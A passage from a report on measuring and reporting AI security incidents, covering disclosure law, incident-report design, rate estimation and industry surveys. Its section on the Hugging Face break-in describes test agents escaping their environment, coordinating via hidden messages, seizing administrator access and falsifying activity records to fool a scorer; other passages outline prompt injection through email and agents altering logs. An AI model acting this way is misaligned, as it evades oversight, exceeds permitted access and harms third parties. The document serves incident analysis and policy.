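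More than 15 organisations, including banks, security firms and technology companies, were collaborating on the scheme at its launch. That shows interest, but how many incidents they have shared is hard to establish from outside. The scheme's confidentiality might persuade companies to contribute, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how many do.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most consequential disclosure of 2026 was not made under any AI-specific law. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to get a better score on the test. One of the two models behind the agents was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's later technical report.

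| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents gain access to the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, having detected the intrusion earlier that week, discloses it |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to the break-in and informs Hugging Face |
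| 21 July | OpenAI publicly acknowledges that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | The evaluation organisation METR publishes an independent investigation |

The victim, Hugging Face, was the first to disclose the incident publicly. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, and the company had notified law enforcement. It recognised that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack but did not know whose model the system used. Without OpenAI's statement five days later, a database editor could reasonably have recorded an attack by an unknown criminal using AI, when the AI developer had in fact lost control of a test.

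OpenAI (2026) made that statement two days after detection, well within the 15 days SB 53 would have allowed, but the detection came late. OpenAI's technical report dates the first related activity to May, when agents began leaving messages for one another on an internal system. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed some of this activity and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the internal system. OpenAI took it offline and resumed cyber testing two days later.

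A wider reporting duty might not have protected Hugging Face. If the compromise found on 5 July had been reportable within 15 days, the report would have been due on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended. A report on the May activity would have been due around 10 June, early enough to matter. But the law would have had to cover rule-breaking by agents that had not yet harmed an outside party, and the team that noticed the activity would have had to recognise its importance.

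Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena had tentatively reached the same conclusion in July. Nobody had died or been injured, and the financial damage was far below $1 billion, which left only the fourth category. They thought the condition about testing was arguably met, because the evaluation was designed to measure hacking skill and not to provoke an attack on a real company. Deception was harder to judge, because no public information at the time showed whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Increased catastrophic risk seemed hardest to establish.

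The investigation weakened one of those doubts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had researched ways to falsify their activity records because they believed the automated scorer would read them. About 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small in scale. That is considerable evidence of deception, and it became public 16 days after the state official had ruled out a duty to report. The evidence doesn't settle whether the incident demonstrated increased catastrophic risk, but it does show the flaw that Arnold and Llerena had identified in the law's design: a developer must establish contested facts before it has to report, although reports are supposed to help authorities establish them.

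METR and its partner, Redwood Research, could investigate only because OpenAI let them. Three investigators spent six days in total on OpenAI's premises. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for the analysis. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, and METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the text acknowledged. The terms excluded the activity in May, the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, and the company's handling of the incident. The investigation therefore provides good evidence about how the agents behaved, but almost none about whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

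The investigators also acknowledged that their concern that harsh treatment might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in had influenced some of their editorial judgements, though they stood by their conclusions. Arnold and Llerena see the same problem in voluntary disclosure generally, since a company that volunteers details attracts more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet. They propose a wider reporting trigger, with a light first notice and a fuller account once the company has contained the incident. Authorities would also have powers to demand missing facts. On 18 November the Governor of California, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), announced recommendations to expand incident reporting, which are not yet law.

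### What a report on a compromised agent needs

Widening the trigger for reporting would bring in more reports, but those containing only a date and a short description would rarely explain how an agent went wrong. Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts from universities and industry to identify 17 elements an investigator needs.

An incident report should cover both what the design permitted and what the agent did. It should list the tools available to the agent and the tools it called, with the exact inputs and responses. It should also state how much autonomy the designers allowed and how much the agent exercised at the time. If an agent wrote code that exposed private data, it matters whether a person pressed "approve" before the code went live or had told the agent to carry on without asking. If several agents were involved, investigators need to know how the agents were meant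 to work together, which ones took part, and what messages they exchanged.

Memory needs separate treatment because its contents change. The experts want a record of everything the agent read and wrote, with the origin of any outside data, and a full copy of any memory the agent could alter. Some of the text that steered the agent may exist only while it runs, so the operator has to save it then, in a form that nobody can later edit without detection.

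Delegation is easy to miss in an ordinary log. For example, if an employee's assistant reads a malicious email and asks a finance agent to pay an invoice, the payment system records a valid request from the finance agent's account, and nothing looks wrong. Tracing the payment back to the email requires a record of the full chain of delegation, including the identity and permissions behind each step.

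Existing forms collect little of this. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, MITRE's reporting scheme was built for AI systems in general, while an earlier framework for analysing agent incidents focuses on incidents other than security breaches. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, but does not specifically require them to record tool calls, changes to memory or delegation. The six-month minimum for keeping the logs can also be too short. If an attacker plants an instruction in January and the agent first acts on it in August, the operator may have a record of the resulting theft but not of the instruction that caused it.

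The Hugging Face investigation shows why such detail is useful and why it is hard to gather and analyse. About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack, so investigators could not have seen the coordination from the records of any single agent. But METR's investigators had to read some 1,300 very long activity records. They delegated much of the work to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable, and a small part of the relevant activity was missing from their data. An ordinary company would struggle to do as well. Pustozerova and colleagues leave open which of the 17 elements should be compulsory, and nobody has yet shown that organisations can supply them all within a legal deadline.

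### Risks in the reports themselves

A detailed report can also help an attacker. The 17 elements include the authentication tokens that an agent used, so someone who stole a report could use any tokens that still worked to gain access. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore separate the evidence that an operator keeps from the smaller part that it discloses, but they do not settle which evidence should be disclosed.

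They also warn that someone could attack a company because it must report, hoping the report will reveal trade secrets. An attacker who knows what a reporting scheme looks for could design an attack that leaves no trace in the required fields. A compromised agent might alter its own logs, which the falsified records in the OpenAI case make much more plausible. If companies use agents to write or analyse the reports, an attacker can try to manipulate those agents too.

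Publishing only totals can still reveal confidential information. If an authority releases a category once it contains five reports, a competitor who files four false ones will learn from the published total that a real fifth exists. Readers of California's yearly summaries may also guess which company an anonymous entry concerns, because so few companies develop frontier models.

Companies report less when they fear exposure, and Pustozerova and colleagues look to aviation for a remedy. EU aviation rules combine mandatory and voluntary reporting of safety occurrences, require authorities to remove identifying details, and protect people from punishment when they report honest mistakes. The comparison has limits because an attacker may have written part of an AI incident record, which is rarely a concern with flight records.

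## How a count becomes a rate

The number of incidents in a database depends on how much people use AI, how often that use leads to an incident, and how many of those incidents reach the database. As a formula:

recorded incidents = exposure × incident rate × reporting propensity

Suppose companies' agents complete 10 million tasks in a year, one task in 100,000 causes an incident, and one incident in five enters the database. The agents then cause 100 incidents, but the database contains only 20 of them.

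Because the three quantities multiply, the change in the incident rate is the growth factor for recorded incidents divided by the growth factors for exposure and reporting propensity. The AI Incident Database's annual total grew by a factor of 1.55 between 2024 and 2025. Nobody has measured exposure across everything that database covers, from robotaxis to deepfakes, so the growth figures for use and reporting in this table are illustrative.

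| Growth in use | Growth in reporting propensity | Implied change in incidents per unit of use |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled | None | 1.55 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.78, a fall of about 22% |
| Doubled | 20% | 1.55 ÷ (2 × 1.2) ≈ 0.65, a fall of about 35% |
| 30% | None | 1.55 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 1.2, a rise of about 20% |

The count alone doesn't show which of these cases applies. With constant reporting, the incident rate rose if use grew by less than 55% and fell if use grew by more. The actual number of incidents can also grow while the rate falls. In the second row, the rate falls by a third, but the actual number of incidents grows by 29% (1.55 ÷ 1.2).

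### From event to record

Reporting propensity is the product of several probabilities. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters between an event and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was responsible, make a record that survives, and get that record to a person who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

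Small changes at each filter compound. If an incident has a 70% chance of passing each of six filters, its chance of passing all six is about 12%. If each chance rises to 75%, the overall chance rises to about 18%, which increases the count by 51% with no change in the number of incidents. That increase is almost as large as the AI Incident Database's rise in 2025.

Thefts by prompt injection probably often fail at the second filter, because a company may discover that customer records have left its network without tracing the loss to its AI assistant. The company may also miss the theft entirely. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. People are unlikely to report an attack like EchoLeak, which gave the user nothing unusual to notice.

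Publicity also affects reporting. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) cites Atherton, the database's editor, who attributes part of the rise in incidents to closer media scrutiny of AI. Scrutiny tends to grow as AI use spreads, so their effects on the count are hard to separate. If the incident rate stays constant while use doubles and publicity raises reporting by 20%, the count grows by a factor of 2.4. An analyst who divided by use alone would wrongly conclude that AI had become 20% more dangerous.

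### How fast the use of agents is growing

Some measured figures for agents come from Salesforce, which sells agents. OODA Loop's *Agentic AI workforce is more than doubling year on year, says Salesforce* reports that the company's customers had an average of five agents each in February 2025 and 13 in April 2026, which is growth of 7% a month. Salesforce puts growth in the number of tasks its agents complete at 15% a month, and its *Agentic Enterprise Index* reports that the average number of agent actions per account grew by 31% a month over 15 months.

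These rates diverge widely over a year. The last column of the table is based on a hypothetical tripling of incidents involving these agents in that time.

| Measure of use | Monthly growth | Growth over 12 months at that pace | Change in incidents per unit of use if incidents tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents per customer | 7% | ×2.3 | Up 33% |
| Tasks completed | 15% | ×5.4 | Down 44% |
| Actions per account | 31% | ×26 | Down 88% |

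An analyst could therefore report that agents had become a third more dangerous or almost 90% safer, depending on the denominator. The best denominator depends on the kind of incident. For stolen credentials, the number of agents is reasonable, since each agent has an account that could be stolen. For destructive mistakes, the number of actions makes more sense. For prompt injection, the ideal would be the amount of outside content that agents read, which none of the three figures measures.

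The figures for agents per customer cover only customers that had agents in production in every month of the period, so they leave out companies that gave up on agents or started late. Averages per customer also don't reflect growth in the number of customers, so total exposure may have grown faster than these averages.

The numerator also has to match the denominator. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a failure that recurs, or that affects many deployments of one model, counts as one incident or many. Some records in the Agent Incident Registry cover a whole campaign, so dividing the number of records by billions of agent actions would produce a tiny number that nobody could interpret as the risk per action.

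### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Epidemiologists have long faced the same difficulty, since they rarely know how many people a pathogen has reached or how many cases have gone unreported. Mengesha and colleagues borrow the epidemiologists' practice of estimating harm and exposure separately. Their method begins with a precise question in the form "Among [subjects] that [have an opportunity for harm], how many [risk events] per [period]?" A security team might ask, "Among companies whose AI assistants read outside email, how many lose data to prompt injection per year?"

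The analyst then estimates harm and exposure in two periods. The best evidence is a direct measurement from an authoritative source. If there isn't one, the analyst combines partial sources or, as a last resort, asks experts for a plausible range. If the range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, the analyst abstains. The analyst uses the number recorded in incident databases only as a lower limit on harm.

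With H for harm events, E for exposure, and subscripts for the two periods, the trends are:

exposure trend = ln(E₂ ÷ E₁)

trend in harm per unit of exposure = ln(H₂ ÷ H₁) − ln(E₂ ÷ E₁)

The logarithms turn division into subtraction, so a positive result means growth and a negative one means decline. The signs of the two trends place each question in one of four categories:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
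|---|---|---|
| Harm per unit of exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per unit of exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

To allow for uncertainty, the analyst gives each estimate a factor u, so that the true value has a 95% chance of lying between the estimate divided by u and the estimate multiplied by u. A program draws random values from these ranges many times and records which category each draw falls into. It treats a trend within 0.05 of zero, or about 5%, as flat. It also moves weight to a fifth category, "unclassifiable", when a trend's direction varies between draws.

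Mengesha and colleagues could classify only two of the five questions they worked through. One concerned self-driving cars in the US, for which a federal agency collects mandatory crash reports. Crashes that met the criteria rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles. Crashes per mile therefore fell by about 42%, and the classification "mitigating" received 91% of the weight.

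Even here, the exposure estimate is weak. The 2025 mileage is scaled up from figures for Waymo, the largest operator, using its share of the industry. Mengesha and colleagues averaged two estimates of that share: 49%, from miles driven, and 68%, from crash reports. The fall in crashes per mile would be about 54% using only the first estimate and about 21% using only the second. The second also assumes that Waymo's cars crash as often per mile as other operators' cars, which is part of what the calculation is meant to measure.

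The other classified question asked how often chatbots in the US encourage, or fail to discourage, suicide or self-harm when users seek support. The estimates were 2.4 million such responses among 4 million conversations in 2024, and 4 million among 12 million in 2025. "Mitigating" received 58.6% of the weight and "unclassifiable" 31.6%. However, Mengesha and colleagues calculated the harm by multiplying the number of conversations by OpenAI's published percentages of undesired responses. The fall in harm per conversation therefore reflects the improvement OpenAI reported for its own chatbot, applied to all the others.

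### The cybersecurity case

One of the three unclassifiable questions was about security: of the financial firms with more than 1,000 employees that face AI-enabled cyberattacks, how many suffer data breaches each year? The main source was Verizon's annual breach report, which pools cases from investigators, insurers, police forces and information-sharing groups.

| Breaches in finance and insurance | November 2023 to October 2024 | November 2024 to October 2025 | Change |
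|---|---|---|---|
| Large organisations | 117 | 50 | −57% |
| Organisations of unknown size | 648 | 892 | +38% |
| All organisations | 927 | 1,300 | +40% |

Breaches at large firms appear to have more than halved while breaches across the sector rose by 40%. Mengesha and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to noise and to changes in who contributed data to Verizon. The size of most breached organisations is unknown, so a small change in how contributors record size could account for the fall.

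None of the sources recorded whether attackers had used AI. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that practically all sophisticated attacks on the sector now involve it. That makes the question answerable in principle, but the answer would be about cybercrime in general, because if every attack counts as AI-enabled, any rise in breaches also counts as a rise in AI-enabled breaches.

Exposure was even harder to estimate. It should count every attack the firms faced, including the ones that failed. But breaches made up about 87% of Verizon's incidents at large financial firms in the first period and 96% in the second, probably because firms deal with failed attacks internally and call in outside investigators only after a breach, rather than because almost every attack succeeded. It is easier to count the firms themselves, perhaps 1,500 to 2,500 worldwide, but that doesn't measure how often each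 one is attacked.

Mengesha and colleagues suggest that the authorities to which financial firms report breaches may hold enough data for a proper estimate. That may work for breaches in general, but firms need not mention AI in those reports, so the authorities would have the same gap in their data.

Counts of deepfake investment scams have a similar problem. Complaints of investment fraud to the FBI rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, but only the 2025 figures include a count of those that mentioned AI. Older surveys suggest that 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or consumer bureau. If that share had risen to 7.2%, complaints would have increased by nearly as much even if the number of victims had stayed the same.

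### Correcting for delay and attention

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes a different idea from epidemiology. When health agencies can't measure an outbreak precisely, they still declare which phase it is in, so that officials know how to respond. The paper proposes six phases for a type of AI incident: no evidenced occurrence, rare, rapidly expanding, endemic and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, and rare and mitigated.

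Their method first corrects for reporting delay. Recent months always look quieter than they were, because some of their incidents have yet to reach the database. The correction is:

estimated incidents = incidents recorded so far ÷ share normally recorded by this point

If a database has usually recorded 40% of a month's incidents by this point, and it has recorded 20 so far, the estimate for the month is 50. Reporting delays vary greatly by subject. The average was 170 days for self-driving car incidents in the AI Incident Database, while the median was one day for deepfakes after 2021. Delays for security incidents may be closer to those for self-driving cars, because explanations of breaches often come late.

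Delays in recording incidents can also distort annual growth. Suppose that when Stanford HAI took its figures from the AI Incident Database, the database held 95% of the 2024 incidents it would eventually record, but only 85% of those from 2025. With these invented shares, correcting for the missing incidents would raise the growth factor from 1.55 to 1.74.

The next step accounts for exposure and media attention. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues fitted this equation to monthly counts:

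log(expected incidents) = a + b₁ × time + b₂ × time² + b₃ × media attention + log(exposure)

The data determine a and the three b values. The exposure term, called an offset, has no b multiplier. This makes expected incidents double whenever exposure doubles, so the other terms describe the rate. Media attention is measured by the volume of Google searches for "deepfake". A one-standard-deviation increase in searches went with 88% more incidents, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect (p = 0.12). Searches may also rise *because* deepfakes are doing more harm, in which case correcting for searches removes part of what the model should measure.

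Finally, researchers can use statistical models to look for changes of phase. A hidden Markov model assumes each month belongs to one of several unobserved states, each with its own typical level of incidents and chances of switching to another. Abraham and colleagues used a six-state model for self-driving cars. For deepfakes they used changepoint detection, which splits a series wherever the split improves the fit by more than a set penalty.

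The self-driving data were too sparse for the hidden Markov model. No month had more than four incidents, 57% had none, and the model ended up with a separate state for each whole number of incidents. Abraham and colleagues kept six states only to match their six phases. They assigned the phases using simple rules instead, based on each month's level and recent trend.

### A test against mandatory records

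Self-driving cars allowed an unusually direct test of whether a news-based database can reveal a trend. Companies testing them in California must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days, and their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database from 2019 to early 2025.

The two records barely moved together. Their monthly correlation was 0.12, and shifting one by up to six months to allow for delay raised it to only 0.20. When Abraham and colleagues assigned phases to each record separately, the phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. This gives a kappa of 0.06, which means almost no agreement beyond chance.

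In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions in state records fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but incidents in the AI Incident Database rose because the press was covering the story. For a few months, the public count made the danger appear to be growing, although a major source of it had been removed. A large AI security breach could have the same effect if companies tighten their controls while journalists search for similar cases.

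Abraham and colleagues conclude that models can't determine phases from such data alone and that experts must interpret the results. Their demonstration supports this only weakly. They read the reports themselves and chose Cruise's arrival and departure as turning points, with no independent panel to show whether other experts would agree.

Their second case, deepfakes, shows how much a poor measure of exposure can matter. They approximated exposure by the number of users who had starred eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a site for sharing software, with older stars counting for less. This measures interest in the tools, not how many deepfakes people make. In the more detailed of two analyses, February to September 2025 had 13.2 incidents a month, the most of any period, yet the adjusted risk was close to its historical average. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk really returned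 to normal or the number of stars grew faster than the number of incidents.

The adjusted figure is the gap between the actual number of incidents and the number the equation predicts. Because the equation already includes a trend over time, a value near zero means that incidents followed the fitted trend, which may be rising steeply.

Neither case concerns cybersecurity. The AI Incident Database's recent roundups contain about four security records a month, which is more than it has averaged for self-driving cars but still little data for a model with six states. No state agency collects a mandatory count of hijacked agents that could be used to check the results.

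### The insurance index

The broadest attempt at a rate comes from the insurance industry. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) wanted an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. They report an analysis by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, which found that incidents involving frontier AI grew 3.77-fold between 2023 and 2025 while usage grew 19.26-fold. Incidents per unit of usage therefore fell by about 80%.

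Both figures are averages of several series, each of which starts at 1 in 2023 where data for that year exist.

| Incident index | Usage index |
|---|---|
| Generative and frontier AI incidents in the AI Incident Database | Monthly users of Google's Gemini |
| OpenAI's content moderation, user notices and child-protection reports | Weekly users of ChatGPT |
| Anthropic's account bans and child-protection reports | Daily messages to ChatGPT, from 2024 |
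| Lawsuits over generative or frontier AI | Tokens, or pieces of text, that models process |
| | Business spending on access to models, counted twice |

Trout and colleagues tested whether any one source was responsible for the result by removing one series at a time. The incident-to-usage ratio in 2025 was still between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level. They also removed series in pairs. Across all variants, the ratio fell in 44 of 45. The exception left only the companies' own disclosures in the incident index, and these have little data for 2023.

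These tests show that the result doesn't depend on a single series, but they don't show that the series measure the right thing. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that the incident index mixes realised harms, thwarted misuse and unproven allegations. Three yearly points are also too few to establish a statistical trend. The usage data lean towards consumers, although insurers are mainly concerned with businesses and agents.

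Several biases affect the size of the fall. Companies that spend more on detection find more violations, which inflates the incident index. Under-reporting lowers the index, and Trout and colleagues suspect it is growing as AI failures become routine and less newsworthy. Token counts overstate growth in use because newer models generate long chains of reasoning before they answer and Google runs AI on its search queries.

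The index divides *recorded* incidents by usage, so the 80% fall combines changes in the incident rate and in the share of incidents reported. If that share halved over the two years, the actual rate fell by about 61%. The share would have to have fallen by 80% for the actual rate not to have fallen at all. That seems unlikely for lawsuits, but nobody has measured it.

Comparing incidents and usage at the same company avoids some of the mixing and gives a much less dramatic result. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew by a factor of 5.1 while daily messages to ChatGPT grew by a factor of 5.8, so actions and reports per message fell by only about 12%. Trout and colleagues think better detection may be hiding a larger improvement. They excluded one bulk deletion of shared ChatGPT links from the 2024 data because it made up over 80% of the actions OpenAI took on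 its own initiative that year, which means a single change of company policy could have determined the trend.

The index is even weaker as evidence about security, because child-protection reports, account bans and copyright suits have little to do with whether an attacker can hijack a company's agent. AI use has probably grown faster than the total number of recorded AI incidents, but nobody has shown that it has grown faster than the number of AI security incidents.

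### Severe incidents disappear in averages

A rate also gives every incident equal weight, whatever the loss. The expected loss from a given amount of use is the incident rate times the average loss per incident. If the rate falls by 80% while the average loss grows tenfold, the expected loss doubles.

Trout and colleagues see signs that the worst losses are growing. In 2022 the typical case was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025 a Minnesota solar company was suing Google over false statements in its AI search results, which the company blamed for the loss of contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. These prominent cases do not measure the average loss, but they show that losses from single incidents can grow even while the rate of incidents falls.

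Abraham and colleagues found a hint of the same pattern with self-driving cars. The number of incidents in the AI Incident Database was flat over time, but a total that gave serious incidents more weight rose slightly (p = 0.08). But the severity ratings were of poor quality. None of the 75 incidents had the highest rating, although at least two involved deaths.

Averages are particularly misleading when many losses can happen at once. According to Trout and colleagues, more than 80% of deployments depend on three AI model providers. A flaw in one provider's model could affect thousands of companies on the same day, after years in which the incident rate looked low. Insurers face this problem with hurricanes, where the average of several calm years is a poor guide to how much money to hold in reserve.

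### What voluntary reports can and cannot measure

NASA has collected voluntary, confidential reports of aviation incidents since 1976 without treating them as a measure of how often incidents occur. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can submit reports to its Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, funds the system and offers limited immunity from penalties to people who report within ten days.

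The FAA warns that the reports represent only a portion of similar events, because awareness of the system and motivation to report differ between groups. It therefore advises that they "should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends". An increase in reports might mean that flying had become more dangerous, or that an airline had encouraged its pilots to file. NASA does not verify or validate the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*.

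The reports are still useful for finding hazards and understanding why people make mistakes. The NASA paper *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* describes them as a complement to mandatory, statistical and monitoring data. It also notes that voluntary schemes usually have to exclude criminal acts from their protections. This limits reporting more in AI security, because many of the important incidents begin with a crime, although the reporting company is normally the victim.

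The AI incident databases can be useful in the same way, by showing how an agent came to delete a database or how an injected instruction got past a filter. Measuring a rate requires rules more like California's for self-driving cars, which make companies report both their collisions and their mileage. For agents, that would mean reporting both confirmed security incidents and the number of tasks completed, using the same definitions every year. By contrast, California's SB 53 does not require reports to include how much people used the model.

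## What organisations say about their own incidents

Unlike incident databases, surveys have a denominator, the number of organisations that responded. If 80 of 1,000 organisations report an incident, the share is 8%, whether or not the press heard about any of the incidents. But this share isn't an incident rate, because an organisation with one agent and one incident counts the same as one with thousands of agents and fifty incidents. The number of incidents can vary widely between affected organisations. In DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the UK government's annual survey of cyber attacks in general, UK businesses that experienced cyber crime had a median of three crimes in a year but a mean of 19.

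In published surveys, the share of respondents reporting AI incidents ranges from 8% to 88%. Much of this spread comes from differences in the events, periods and people the surveys cover.

### The AI Index and McKinsey survey

The lowest figure comes from a survey of business leaders that the AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey have run twice. According to Stanford HAI, the share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. The share answering "no" fell from 89% to 87%, while the share answering "unknown" rose from 3% to 5%. The survey uses the OECD's definition of an incident, so near misses should not count.

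The two samples differed. McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* describes the first as more than 750 leaders in 38 countries, working in law, data, engineering, risk, finance and other fields. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* describes the second as about 500 organisations, surveyed between December 2025 and January 2026. Its respondents were directly responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk management or investment. This survey had no responses from China.

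Even with random samples of this size, the change between the two years would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the true share could have risen from 8% to 11% without the survey showing it.

Among organisations that had incidents, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Stanford HAI presents this as an increase in the number of incidents, while McKinsey calls incident frequency stable.

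Stanford HAI's charts give only percentages, but the number of organisations they represent can be worked out. For 2025, eight per cent of about 500 is about 40, and 38 is the only whole number close to 40 that can produce all the published percentages. The same reasoning gives 64 organisations for 2024. Both results assume that McKinsey did not weight the answers.

| Incidents per affected organisation | 2024 | Implied organisations | 2025 | Implied organisations |
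|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 42% | 27 | 29% | 11 |
| 3–5 | 30% | 19 | 50% | 19 |
| 6–9 | 13% | 8 | 13% | 5 |
| 10 or more | 11% | 7 | 8% | 3 |
| Unknown | 5% | 3 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | | 64 | | 38 |

On this reconstruction, the number of organisations reporting three to five incidents was 19 in both 2024 and 2025. If the 2024 proportions had held, 11 of the 38 affected organisations in 2025 would have been in that group, so the 20-point rise amounts to a difference of eight organisations. If the samples were random, the 95% confidence interval for the rise would be about 1 to 40 points.

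Affected organisations had an average of 4.0 incidents in 2024 and 4.2 in 2025, taking the midpoint of each range and counting "10 or more" as ten. The average barely changed because the share of organisations with ten or more incidents fell. The survey is therefore weak evidence that affected organisations are having more incidents. It is somewhat better evidence that they are less satisfied with their response, since the share rating it "good" or "excellent" fell from 67% to 42%.

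### Surveys with higher figures

Surveys of security and technology staff mostly produce much higher figures. Kroll, which sells cybersecurity and incident-response services, found that 76% of organisations had a security incident involving AI applications or models in the past two years. Kelly (2026), in *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”*, reports a poll by the software company ServiceNow on agent-related incidents in the past year. Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents, also found a figure of 88%, but DIGIT's *Half of firms report AI agent security incidents* (2026) gives Gravitee's latest figure as 52%.

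In a survey by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), 65% of organisations reported that an AI agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorised access, according to Mascellino (2026) in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*. All the respondents worked at organisations that were deploying or evaluating agents, according to *94% of Enterprises Trust Their AI Agents Aren't Over-Provisioned*, an announcement by the survey's sponsor, Cequence Security.

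The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit association, ran two surveys for security vendors. The share of organisations reporting an AI agent incident was 47% in *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) and 65% in *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026). It was only 19.5% in *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026), by the security vendor NeuralTrust.

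IBM's annual study of data breaches, which the Ponemon Institute conducts, covers only organisations that have had a breach. IBM (2025) reported that 13% of them had a breach of AI models or applications, and IBM (2026) put the share at more than 20%.

| Survey | Share | What respondents reported | Period | Respondents | Sponsor's business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Index and McKinsey | 8% | AI incident with actual harm | 2024; 2025 | Over 750 leaders; about 500 organisations | Consulting, including on AI governance |
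| NeuralTrust | 19.5% | "a security incident related to AI agents" | Any time | 164 security and data leaders | Agent security |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Zenity | 47% | Security incident involving an agent | One year | 445 IT and security professionals | Agent security |
| Gravitee, via DIGIT | 52% | Agent-related security or privacy incident | One year | 900 senior technology leaders, UK and US | Agent management |
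| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security | 65% | Agent-related incident | One year | 418 IT and security professionals | Agent identity and access |
| EMA, for Cequence Security | 65% | Agent acted outside its scope or authorised access | Not given | 202 IT and security leaders, firms with 1,000 or more staff | Application and agent security |
| Kroll | 76% | Security incident involving AI applications or models | Two years | 1,000 cybersecurity decision-makers, 10 countries | Cybersecurity and incident response |
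| Gravitee, earlier survey | 88% | Agent-related security or privacy incident, "experienced or suspected" | One year | 750 technology chiefs and vice-presidents | Agent management |
| ServiceNow, via Kelly | 88% | Agent-related security incident | One year | Cybersecurity leaders at UK firms, number not given | Business software, including agent management |
| IBM, 2025 | 13% | Breach of AI models or applications | Year to February 2025 | 600 organisations with a data breach | Security software and consulting |
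| IBM, 2026 | Over 20% | Breach targeting AI models or applications | Year to February 2026 | 602 organisations with a data breach | Security software and consulting |

All the sponsors sell products or advice that an alarming result could help promote. Token Security and Zenity also helped write their survey questionnaires. But a commercial interest doesn't guarantee a high figure, as NeuralTrust's 19.5% shows.

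### Why the answers differ

The definition of an incident makes a large difference even within one survey. In EMA's survey of 202 organisations, 29% (about 59) reported measurable impact from an agent's out-of-scope action, while 36% had a near miss that they caught before it did material damage. If an incident requires realised harm, only the 29% counts. TechInformed notes that EMA's report does not break down the impacts by type or severity, so the 29% could cover a wide range of harm.

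The UK government's survey shows the same effect for cybersecurity in general. DSIT found that 43% of businesses had experienced a breach or attack in the past year, 19% had been victims of a cyber crime, and 3% had been victims of one other than phishing. The largest figure is about 14 times the smallest, although all three cover the same businesses in the same year.

Counting suspected incidents also raises the total. Gravitee's 88% combines incidents that firms experienced with ones they only suspected, and the announcement does not separate them. Some respondents may also count vulnerabilities, because a survey that asks about incidents "involving" AI leaves that choice to them. If a security team finds that an agent could have read the payroll files but has no sign that it did, one respondent might call this a vulnerability and another a security incident.

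The same wording can cover attacks that merely *use* AI. A deepfake call to a finance department arguably involves an AI application, although nobody attacked the company's own AI. IBM's breach study reports the two separately. Over 20% of organisations had a breach targeting their AI, while one in four malicious breaches were AI-enabled, mostly through deepfake impersonation and AI-enabled malware. In a separate IBM survey with the security company Palo Alto Networks, 61% of leaders reported a compromise of their organisation's "AI models, assets, or data". That is about three times the share in the breach study, even though every organisation in the breach study had been breached. A respondent could easily read "data" as including ordinary company data.

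Kroll's two-year period accounts for part of its high figure. If every organisation had the same chance of an incident each year, and the two years were independent, 76% over two years would correspond to 51% in one:

1 − √(1 − 0.76) ≈ 0.51

That is close to Gravitee's 52%. The true one-year figure would be higher if the same organisations tend to have incidents every year, because the second year would then add few new victims.

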